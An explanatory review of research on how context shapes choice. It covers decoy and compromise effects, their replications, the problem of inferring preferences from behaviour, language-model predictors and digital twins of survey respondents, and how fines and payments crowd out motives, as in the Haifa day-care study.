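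The critic has a better case with the mink, because the most effort they would make stayed the same when the cues disappeared. We would expect that result if their desire were constant and the cues only changed how often it came to mind. We could apply the same test to the diner. If seeing the trolley makes him order dessert more often but doesn't raise the most he would pay for it, the trolley has probably only reminded him of a desire he already had. If hunger raises the most he would pay, it has done more than remind him.

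## Whether adding an option reliably changes the choice among the others

If people had fixed rankings and learned nothing from the list of options, adding a flat to the list would never make anyone more likely to choose one already on it. The views described so far differ on why it sometimes might. Researchers have looked for such effects since the 1970s, and since 2014 they have argued about whether the best-known one, the attraction effect, occurs much outside a few kinds of laboratory task.

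### The first experiments

Amos Tversky tested the similarity effect in 1972 with gambles, scholarship candidates and visual patterns, using eight people for each. According to Trueblood (2013), all eight showed the effect with gambles and six with candidates, but only three with patterns.

In 1982, Huber and colleagues tested the marketing version of independence, under which a new product takes customers from existing products in proportion to their shares. As described earlier, adding a decoy instead raised the target's share.

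Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in 1989. He also found that the attraction effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. In 1992, he and Tversky asked people to choose between two Minolta cameras, one at about $170 and one at about $240, and half chose each one. When another group could also choose a camera at about $470, 22% took the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

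Simonson and Tversky also offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but 46% now chose the elegant one.

### Relative and absolute shares

The camera experiment shows why it matters how we measure an effect. The middle camera's absolute share, its share of all choices, rose from 50% to 57%. Its relative share leaves out the people who chose the added camera:

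relative share of the target = target's share / (target's share + competitor's share).

This rose from 50% to 57/(57 + 22) ≈ 72%.

When an option is added, any change in the relative shares of the existing options violates independence, but regularity fails only if the absolute share of one of them rises. As the example of the flats showed, only such a rise rules out the explanation that the choices come from a group of people with different fixed rankings.

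If the added option takes a fraction d of the choices, then

target's absolute share = (1 − d) × target's relative share.

Suppose two options each start with 50% of the choices. If an added decoy takes 6%, regularity fails only if the target's share of the remaining choices exceeds 53%. If an added extreme option takes 21%, as the expensive camera did, the middle option's share of the remaining choices must exceed 63%.

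This helps explain the results of *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023), a meta-analysis of 23 papers and 29,538 observations. All three menu effects robustly changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly changed absolute shares. The evidence against independence is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity. Cai and Pleskac also point out that nearly all the experiments used one specific arrangement of attributes, and that leading models of choice disagree about what would happen with other arrangements.

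Many recent experiments don't include a menu with only the two original options, A and B. They compare a menu that has a decoy for A with a menu that has a decoy for B. We can still use them to test regularity. If people had to choose between A and B alone, the two shares would add up to 100%. So if neither decoy raises its target's share, A's share with A's decoy and B's share with B's decoy can't add up to more than 100%.

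### Pictures and words instead of numbers

In most of the early experiments, people compared numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that the attraction effect depends on presenting options this way. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, count four positive results among the five tests with numerical attributes that Frederick, Lee and Baskin ran. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect only twice when they used pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience, such as tasting a drink. They also repeated several earlier experiments that hadn't relied on numbers, this time with people at picnics, and none of the effects reappeared.

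Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn published similar results the same year, from 91 choice problems. They found a significant attraction effect in 24% of the 37 problems that used numbers and in 4% of the 54 that used pictures or words. The 4% is close to what chance alone would produce. Even with numbers, most problems showed no significant effect, although a test of a single problem can easily miss a modest one.

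Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect under all conditions. As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* summarizes their reply, the effect may fail to appear when:

- people already strongly prefer one of the original options
- they can't easily see that the target is better than the decoy
- they differ in how much weight they give each attribute
- they find the decoy especially repellent or attractive.

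Some of the 2014 experiments seem to have failed to meet these conditions. In one, people chose between photographs of an apple and an orange, and the decoy was a mouldy apple or a bruised orange. Seeing a mouldy apple may well make people find apples less appealing.

The reply is reasonable, since an option that nobody recognizes as worse than the target isn't really a decoy. But it also narrows the claim, because people often have strong preferences among the things they buy. And in 2021, even when Trendl and colleagues chose film titles that met all the conditions, they found an effect of almost exactly zero.

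Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, expected decoys to work with pictures of quantities and to work less well, or backfire, with pictures of qualities. We can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, for example, but we can't compare typefaces that way.

In their first experiment, nearly 1,500 people chose between photographs of a big, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Without a decoy, 42.5% chose the big bottle. When there was also a big bottle that wasn't full, 69.9% chose the full big bottle. Brendl and colleagues left out the 24 people who chose a decoy, which inflates the second figure a little. But even if all 24 had chosen the decoy for the big bottle, the full big bottle's share of all choices would have been about 67%, so the result clearly violates regularity.

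The result was different when people chose a logo for an imaginary business. The target and the competitor differed only in typeface. The decoy had the target's typeface but uneven spacing between the letters, and only 1.5% of the people who saw it chose it. Adding it reduced the target's share from 55% to 46%. Brendl and colleagues found the same reversal, called a repulsion effect, with scarves and arrow signs. This may happen because people group the two similar options together and count the flaw in one against both.

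A repulsion effect is at least as hard to reconcile with fixed rankings as an attraction effect. The competing logo's share rose from 45% to about 53%, even counting the people who chose the decoy, so regularity failed here too.

### Rectangles and the arrangement of the options

Menu effects don't require preferences. Trueblood had 53 students judge which of three rectangles had the largest area. One was tall, another was wide with the same area, and the third, the decoy, was a slightly smaller version of one of them. With the most effective kind of decoy, one rectangle got 56% of the choices when the decoy resembled it, and the other got 51% when the decoy resembled that one. These shares add up to 107%, so the judgements slightly violated regularity, which allows at most 100%. Other groups of students showed a similarity effect and a compromise effect, though the compromise effect fell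 just short of statistical significance.

The students could not have been drawing conclusions about a seller or justifying a taste. But the judgements were difficult, so they might have used the decoy to help estimate the areas, as in the model of Howes and colleagues.

Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth report in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* that the attraction effect appears when the rectangles are close together in a row but reverses when they form a triangle. They also describe experiments in which researchers swapped the rows and columns of a table of products. With one product per row, people showed attraction and compromise effects, but the similarity effect reversed. With one product per column, the similarity effect appeared, the attraction effect almost vanished, and the compromise effect reversed.

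*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers an explanation for the results with shapes arranged in a triangle. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, but its area is 40, while the other two each have an area of 50. Anyone who judges by area will see that the decoy is smaller than both, so it gives no special support to the target. The researchers designed star shapes for which the decoy was more clearly inferior to the target than to the competitor. These produced an attraction effect even when arranged in a triangle, while rectangles in the same arrangement produced no effect on average, rather than a reversal.

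*Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* (2025) reports another experiment that found no reliable decoy effect. Fifty people made 400 judgements each in a task earlier given to rhesus monkeys. The researchers had predicted an effect. They suspect that the shapes were too far apart for people to compare closely, but they didn't test this by varying the distance.

*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of presentation. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected data, so they couldn't adjust their main tests to suit the results. In the part of the experiment with decoys, 1,996 Americans each made 12 choices among products such as laptops, cars and paper towels. The researchers varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, whether each product had its own row or its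 own column, and the order of the three options. The attraction effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations.

| Presentation | Target's relative share |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 62% |
| Bar graphs | 58% |
| One product per row | 60% |
| One product per column | 60% |
| Decoy, target, competitor | 66% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 56% |

Turning the table on its side made no difference overall, unlike in the earlier experiments. The order of the options mattered more, and the effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy.

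Hasan and colleagues report relative shares, but we can estimate the absolute ones. The number of choices in their analysis implies that people chose the decoy about 6% of the time, so the target's absolute share was about 0.94 × 60% ≈ 57%. Each product in a pair was the target about half the time, so by the argument about opposite decoys, the target's average share could not have exceeded 50% if regularity held. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that regularity fails for choices of this kind, and no mixture of fixed rankings can explain that failure.

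The experiment doesn't settle the 2014 dispute, because a bar graph still shows quantities. The effect also depended on the products. The target's relative share was roughly 63% for two products that had shown strong effects in an earlier experiment, but 58% for three with new attribute values. Participants also didn't have to buy anything.

### Choices with real consequences

Most other experiments have the same limitation. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu and related effects in leading marketing journals and found that most still asked about imaginary purchases. When people spend their own money, the results differ between effects. In a 2017 study, Lichters and colleagues found a stronger attraction effect when choices had financial consequences, whereas Müller and colleagues found a weaker compromise effect in studies from 2010 and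 2012. Lang also cites a 2024 study by Fridman and colleagues in which the attraction effect was weaker when people could try a sample.

Field experiments are rare. Kato and colleagues ran one on a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. In their example, an artist offers a plan for 300 yen and a better one for 500. The decoy is a plan for 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. From 8,578 artists who had two plans, the researchers chose 7,584 at random and sent them emails encouraging them to add a decoy. Only 4.4% did so, compared with 0.9% of the artists who received no email.

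Kato and colleagues conclude that adding a decoy increased sales, but the increase across all the artists they analyzed narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The increase was clear only among artists whose earlier sales were in the middle half. Kato and colleagues report a gain of about 5.7% for that group, but their estimate is 5.75 on a natural log scale, which would mean that sales rose to more than 300 times their previous level. That figure is implausible and probably reflects how few artists followed the advice.

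The gain also came from more subscribers, not from more spending per subscriber. The attraction effect should raise average spending by moving people from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan. In the middle group, average spending on the original two plans did grow faster, but only barely significantly (p = 0.049). It is also doubtful that the 1,000-yen plan is a pure decoy, since some fans may want to give an artist more money.

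In a separate comparison without random assignment, the odds that a new subscriber chose the more expensive of the two original plans were about 1.7 times as high when the artist had added a decoy. There was no such difference before the decoys were added. This fits the attraction effect better, but artists who add a plan may change other things at the same time.

### Other species

Researchers have reported attraction effects in honeybees, hummingbirds, frogs, cats and monkeys. The simplest organism reported to show one is a slime mould, a single cell that creeps towards food and avoids light. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a patch of 5% oatmeal in the light and a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark, and the moulds chose the two about equally often. When the researchers added a patch of 1% oatmeal in the dark, the moulds chose the 3% patch more than three times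 as often as the 5% patch.

A slime mould has no brain, so it can't be choosing an option because the choice is easy to justify. People may show the effect for a different reason. Experiments in which animals feed repeatedly, such as those with hummingbirds, also have the problem that Schuck-Paim and colleagues raised, that an extra option may change how hungry the animal is.

### Which views gain from an effect that depends on format

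If people's rankings were fixed, adding an option would not raise the share choosing any existing option. The results for film titles fit that prediction, but those for olive oil, logos and the products that Hasan and colleagues used do not. So the fact that the effect appears in some formats but not others does not show that preferences are stable.

People with stable preferences might still choose differently when an option is added, because they learn something from the menu. This may explain part of the average effect, but it can't explain why the order of three laptops on a screen mattered, since the order gives no information about the laptops. The estimation model of Howes and colleagues could explain the effect of order if people find it easier to compare options that are side by side.

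The view that context selects reasons explains why the effect depends on people noticing that the target is better than the decoy, and why expecting to justify a choice might strengthen the effect. It doesn't easily explain why the target logo lost support. Hardly anyone chose the badly spaced logo, so people presumably saw that the target was better. To explain the loss, we would have to suppose that the decoy also gave people a reason against the target.

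Among theories in which people value options by comparing them, the registered report gives the most support to those in which people mostly compare neighbouring options, because these predict an effect of order. Range normalization doesn't predict one, since the range of scores stays the same when the options change places.

The constructed view is consistent with all of these results because it implies that format matters. But it doesn't predict which formats will strengthen an effect and which will reverse it, so the results support it less than they would a theory that did. The view that bodily state and cues set the strength of a motive implies little about decoys.

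An experimenter could separate these accounts by starting with the dice test described earlier, in which people see every option before chance decides which ones remain available. The experimenter could next ask everyone whether the target or the decoy is better, so that they all notice the difference. The experimenter could then vary the order of the options and include some decoys that don't extend the range of either attribute.

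| Account | Does a decoy still work after the dice? | Does order still matter? | Does a decoy inside the range work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference or estimation | No | No | No |
| Selected reasons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Range normalization | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To test regularity as well as independence, the experiment would need both original options to serve as the target, or a menu without a decoy. It would also have to be large. Hasan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 choices in each of their 24 conditions for a 95% chance of detecting a relative share of 58%, and the differences between these accounts may be smaller than that effect.

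## How well choices can be predicted in a new context

Judson Brown's measurements of how hard rats pulled towards food were useful because they helped predict what rats would do when they also expected a shock. If a measure of a motive applied only in the context where it was taken, it would just describe one piece of behaviour. So besides asking whether context changes choices, we can ask whether someone's choices in a new context can be predicted from her choices in others.

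One way to predict a person's choices in a new context is to infer what she wants and work out how she would get it there. Another is to extend patterns in past choices without inferring what anyone wants. Inferring what she wants is difficult because many combinations of preferences and decision rules fit the same choices, which is known as the identification problem.

### Many preferences fit the same choices

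Suppose a woman always picks A over B. She may want A, or she may want B and make the same mistake every time. Seeing her choose from more menus doesn't necessarily reveal which is true, as the table shows.

| What she wants | How she chooses | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A most, then B, then C | Takes what she ranks highest | A | A | B |
| C most, then B, then A | Takes what she ranks lowest | A | A | B |
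| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit for each menu | A | A | B |

If we reverse both her ranking and her rule, she still makes the same choices. But a friend buying her a present should get her A if the first row is right and C if the second row is. The second row sounds absurd as a description of a whole life, but we accept that kind of explanation for single decisions. For example, we don't think a chess player who walks into checkmate wanted to lose.

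Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. An explanation fits if

p(R) = the person's behaviour.

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. This is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't reveal the reward function.

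A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write the explanation out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some empty explanations come very close to that limit:

- she wants nothing and simply behaves this way
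- she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds
- she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must include details such as how much an arbitrary number raises the price a person will pay for a keyboard. Putting one minus sign in front of the rewards and another in the planner turns that explanation into its opposite and hardly lengthens the program.

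Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with mostly informal arguments. They prove the point about minus signs, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. That proof is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell whether the woman wants A or wants to avoid it.

### What assumptions about planning add

People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

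A common assumption is that people usually choose what they value more, but with random errors:

p(A) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

This is Luce's rule, with e^u as the weight of each option. If the woman picks A 75% of the time, u(A) − u(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Under the assumption, she can't prefer B, because she would then pick B more often than A.

Assuming that people's errors are random works badly when the errors are systematic. For example, a person may plan to wait for $80 but take $50 when it is available at once. An observer who sees mostly her last-minute choices, and assumes random error, will conclude that she prefers the $50. Owain Evans and colleagues developed models that infer people's preferences together with particular biases, including hyperbolic discounting. Such a model can explain both her plan and her later choice.

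Someone still has to decide that her impatience is a bias and not part of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. Asking her wouldn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and people's accounts of their own values can vary with the order of the questions.

The reply succeeds if we only want a reasonable working answer, since few people would take seriously the idea that someone spends her life skilfully getting what she doesn't want. It helps less with the disagreements about context. Rival theories of the attraction effect make different assumptions about planning, and we can't tell which is right from the choices they are meant to explain. We need cases where they predict different choices, such as the dice test.

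### Predicting choices between gambles

An observer can sometimes predict a person's choice without knowing which explanation of their behavior is true. For example, all three explanations of the woman's choices imply that she will take A.

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of people's choices in almost 10,000 problems, each offering two gambles. They trained neural networks with different restrictions to predict these choices. Networks in which a gamble's value could depend on the other gamble predicted better than networks that had to value each gamble separately. A simpler model did nearly as well as the best networks. It contained more than one way of valuing money and of weighing probabilities, and the problem determined how much each one counted.

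This result supports the idea that valuation depends on context, but doesn't show why it does. People might value gambles by comparing them, or they might use different strategies for different problems, as Payne, Bettman and Johnson suggested. Each problem had only two gambles, so we can't tell from the result how adding a third would change the choice between them.

Psychological theory still helps predict choices, even when large datasets are available. In 2025, Ori Plonsky and colleagues described a machine-learning model that uses the predictions and ideas of a behavioural theory as inputs. It predicted risky choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of purely behavioural models. It also did well in experimental settings it hadn't been trained on.

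### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to predict behaviour in a much wider range of experiments. They described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language and combined the data into a set of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on this dataset to predict each person's next response from the instructions and the person's earlier responses. They called the trained model Centaur.

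The table gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the response a person made, converted from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report. Probabilities in different rows aren't comparable because the experiments offered different numbers of possible responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Model designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
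| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task, third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None tested |

Centaur did best in every row. With a third option, the specialized model did little better than guessing, which would give 33%. But the new contexts were fairly close to the old ones. In the second row, flying carpets replaced the spaceships of the original experiment, while the task stayed much the same. The third row comes from a task in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, so the extra option wasn't a decoy.

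Binz and colleagues also had Centaur simulate choices based on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, the simulated choices showed the same variety as people's, with some runs relying on past rewards, some on planning, and some on a mixture.

Critics accept that Centaur can predict choices but doubt that it explains them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it includes no mechanism for how people decide. The same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy but artificial players with only 35%. This doesn't answer the critics, whose point is that the model could have been trained on artificial players instead.

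*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same responses by entirely different processes, so matching people's responses doesn't show that Centaur thinks as people do.

The critics seem right that predicting a choice doesn't explain it. If Centaur predicted that our diner would take dessert on Tuesday, we still wouldn't know whether his desire had grown or his willpower had lapsed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even a perfect predictor wouldn't settle this. But a good predictor is still useful to theorists, because if it predicts much better than a theory does, the theory leaves out some regularity in the choices.

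### Limiting how options interact

A model can fit every observed menu and still predict nothing about a new one. If each option's utility can depend on the whole menu in any way, we can reproduce any set of choice shares by setting each utility to the logarithm of the option's share. But the model then allows any shares for a menu we haven't observed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, propose a neural network that limits this freedom. They build on an older way of dividing up the utility of option j on a menu S:

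uⱼ(S) = base value + (effect of each other option) + (extra effect of each pair of other options) + ...

An attraction effect appears as a positive effect of the decoy on the target, and a compromise effect as a positive joint effect of the two extreme options on the middle one.

In the example from the first section, the decoy raised the ratio of flat A's share to flat B's from 1 to 1.58, so it added ln 1.58 ≈ 0.46 more to A's utility than to B's. Suppose that a decoy for B, shown without the other decoy, adds 0.30 more to B's utility than to A's. A model that includes only the effects of single options predicts that with both decoys present, the ratio will be e^(0.46 − 0.30) ≈ 1.17. If pairs of options can have extra effects, the ratio could take any positive value, and we need more data to predict it.

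The number of possible effects also grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options have 10 base values and 90 effects of one option on another, but there are 5,120 terms if every combination of options can matter.

DeepHalo controls the order of interaction between options through the number of layers in its network. The first layer averages information about all the options and uses the average to adjust each option's description, which captures the effects of single options. The second layer repeats this with the adjusted descriptions, which adds the effects of pairs. Each further layer adds one more order of interaction, so a researcher can exclude complicated interactions by using fewer layers. The network also learns from features such as rent and travelling time, so it can make predictions about flats that were not in its training data.

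Zhang and colleagues report that DeepHalo predicts at least as well as leading alternatives, and it is easier to interpret than networks that mix all the interactions. However, its predictions don't depend on the order of the options, but people's choices did in Hasan and colleagues' experiment on decoys. A researcher could account for order by including each option's position among the option's features.

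### Simulated individuals

Companies and researchers have begun to use language models to simulate particular people. These simulations are called digital twins. One set is based on data from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. To create a twin, researchers give a language model one person's answers and ask it to respond as that person would.

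In early tests, the twins reproduced most of the effects, but their answers were sometimes more accurate or more sensible than people's. When the twins were asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% gave the right answer, so a misleading number in the question had no effect on them. In another problem, about 45% of people refused a vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins.

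Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies on people from this dataset and on their twins. The twins' answers had an average accuracy of 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.63, and the same language model scored 0.73 with no information about the person. Across people, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20.

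One of the studies tested the attraction and compromise effects by having 501 people and their twins make hypothetical choices between printers, televisions or phone plans. The researchers invented the options so that the language model couldn't have read about them.

| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect | Yes | No |
| Compromise effect | No | No; the target lost choices |
| Twin chose the same as the person, two options | | 58% (50% by chance) |
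| Same, with a decoy | | 59% (33% by chance) |
| Same, with an extreme option | | 55% (33% by chance) |

Peng and colleagues take the missing effects as a sign that twins are "hyper-rational". This may explain why the twins showed no attraction effect, but the people didn't show a compromise effect either, except for those who took longer to choose. The twins' negative result for the compromise effect is hard to interpret because the analysis used the target's share of all choices, which can fall simply because some twins chose the added option. Since the analysis used this share, the people's attraction effect is evidence against regularity as well as independence.

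The twins also chose the target far more often overall than people did. They seem to have been wrong about how attractive the options were, apart from any effect of the menu.

Experiments that a language model has read about can make digital twins look better or worse at predicting choices than they are. People were more likely to choose green energy when it was the default, but the twins showed no clear effect. In an organ donation problem, the default had no clear effect on people but a large one on the twins. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had read about the organ donation study and reproduced its published result. A test of prediction in a new context therefore has to use problems that are new to the model.

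Peng and colleagues also made twins with Centaur. These were more accurate than twins made with the original Llama, but less accurate than those made with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. Centaur may have done poorly because it was trained on one question at a time, without descriptions of individuals. The result suggests that its success in unfamiliar experiments doesn't extend easily to unfamiliar formats.

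### When the situation dictates the choice

An observer can often predict what people will do without knowing anything about them individually. Patient and impatient drivers both stop at a red light. In the 1970s, the psychologist Walter Mischel called situations like this strong, because almost everyone understands them the same way and knows what response they call for. A free Saturday is a weak situation, since people can spend it in many ways. The situational strength hypothesis is that people's behaviour depends less on their personal characteristics in strong situations than in weak ones.

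Much of the evidence comes from studies of job performance. In 2009, Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio combined earlier studies and found that conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations that constrained workers less. In 2015, Timothy Judge and Cindy Zapata found that personality in general predicted performance better in jobs that gave workers more discretion. But when William Cooper and Michael Withey reviewed research in 2009 on the broader hypothesis that personality predicts behavior better in less constraining situations, they found little direct support for it. The job studies also have limits, because occupations differ in many ways besides how much freedom they allow, and conscientiousness is a general trait rather than a motive for a particular act.

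The hypothesis is plausible for extreme cases like the red light, and it affects where we should measure motives. A choice that nearly everyone makes is easy to predict, but we learn little from it about what any one person wants. Someone who stays quiet in a library might be shy or talkative, so her behaviour there is a poor guide to what she will do at a party.

### Human ratings as training data

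Developers of language models depend on such predictions. They ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that would be rated highly. This works only if ratings given in one context are a good guide to the ratings people would give in others.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether the ratings are stable enough. In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged to have the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

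Wording may not cause all these differences, because people are also inconsistent when the wording stays the same. In another dataset, someone rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Average ratings are better evidence of whether wording matters. The two versions of the reactor request averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that wording mattered. For a pair about security research, the averages were 48 and 49, although 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points. Averaging many ratings would therefore remove most of the inconsistency for the security pair but not for the reactor pair.

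Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of reworded items. Rewording had a statistically significant effect for one pair. The average shift was 17.7 points, yet only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the survey is too small to show how common the problem is.

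## How context dependence affects attempts to steer behaviour

Anyone who tries to change what people do has to predict how they will choose in a situation that doesn't exist yet. An employer who offers a bonus expects workers to want the money and still care about the work as much as before. If the bonus changes how much they care, that prediction may be wrong. Similar problems arise for people who rearrange options instead of paying for a choice, and for traders who try to profit from other people's inconsistency.

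### Payments and fines

Economists usually assume that a payment adds to people's existing motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption and argue that it often fails. They distinguish an incentive's direct effect, which comes from the change in costs and benefits, from its indirect effect, which comes from any change in the person's values, such as altruism, fairness or the wish to be a helpful person. An incentive crowds these values out if it weakens them and crowds them in if it strengthens them.

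In their model, a citizen decides how much to contribute to a public project. Her motive for contributing a little more is

b + v, with no subsidy

b + s + v × (1 + c + m × s), with a subsidy of s.

Here b is what she herself gains from the project, and v is the strength of her values when nobody pays her. The number c is the effect of being paid at all, and m is the effect of each extra unit of payment. Under separability, c and m are both zero.

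Suppose v is 10, c is −0.3 and m is −0.02. Without a subsidy, her motive to contribute is 10. With a subsidy of 2, the subsidy and her values add up to 2 + 10 × 0.66 = 8.6, so she contributes less. With a subsidy of 5, they add up to 5 + 10 × 0.6 = 11, so she contributes more. A neighbour with no such values has a v of zero, so even the small subsidy increases the neighbour's contribution. The same payment can therefore encourage selfish people to contribute while discouraging public-spirited people.

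In a 2008 experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, 192 German students could contribute to a common pot. Purely selfish players would have contributed 25 units, but the students averaged 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large bonus raised the average to 53, but selfish players would then have contributed 50, so generosity accounted for only about 3 units, down from about 12 without a bonus.

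Juan Camilo Cárdenas found the opposite among Colombian villagers, who played a game about sharing a natural resource. Without a fine, they took 44% less than selfish players would have, and with a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found some crowding in among 31% of the 50 experiments they surveyed, though crowding out was more common.

Incentives might affect values for several reasons. An incentive can show that the person offering it is greedy or distrustful, make people feel controlled, or make a situation seem like a market, where people expect to look after themselves. In one experiment, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40% less often after receiving toys as rewards.

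Incentives might also have a lasting effect on the preferences people learn. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diets to illustrate how this differs from a response to the situation. They eat more pasta in Italy than they did in their home countries. If they still eat more of it after they go home, they have acquired a new taste. Otherwise, their taste for it depended on the situation. Similarly, removing an incentive tests whether it has changed people's preferences lastingly.

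### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) ran this test at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. Twelve weeks later, these six centres dropped the fine. The table shows the average number of late collections per centre each week.

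| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

In one of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations, the parents' motives don't change. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They tested this by coming late over several weeks, and when the fine ended they still had no reason to expect anything worse.

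Their other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. A teacher who stayed late had been doing parents a favour, and people feel they shouldn't take advantage of a favour. Once lateness had a price, the teacher's extra time became a service that parents could buy as often as they liked. In Dietrich and List's terms, coming late no longer had the property of taking advantage of someone. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

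They concluded that they couldn't tell from their data which of the two explanations was right. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded each family's late arrivals at ten centres. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced and stayed high afterwards, and it rose most in families that had often been late before. This may slightly favour the first explanation, because in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, crowding out is greatest among people with the strongest values, who were presumably the more punctual parents. But punctual parents may have had no use for the extra time.

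Fines don't always backfire. In later online surveys that described a similar fine, people said it would make them late less often. These answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

Incentives sometimes do harm after they end, but not always. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people could remain less cooperative after the incentives ended. But Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 natural resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation, and on average people were no less willing to conserve once the payments stopped.

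The strength of people's existing motives may matter more than whether they are paid. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments with 2,203 adults and a campaign that asked 22,468 former students for donations. Drawing attention to a reward for giving worked better when people had little motivation to give. The model predicts this pattern, because people with weak values have little motivation for a reward to crowd out.

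### Defaults and other nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options and their prices much the same. The best-known kind is a default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Suppose that joining a pension scheme is worth $60 to a worker, and that she would pay $100 to avoid filling in the form to join or leave. She won't sign up herself, but she will stay in if her employer enrols her. Her motives are the same in both cases. A colleague who values the pension at $1,000 will join either way. A default can also change workers' beliefs if they take it as advice from their employer.

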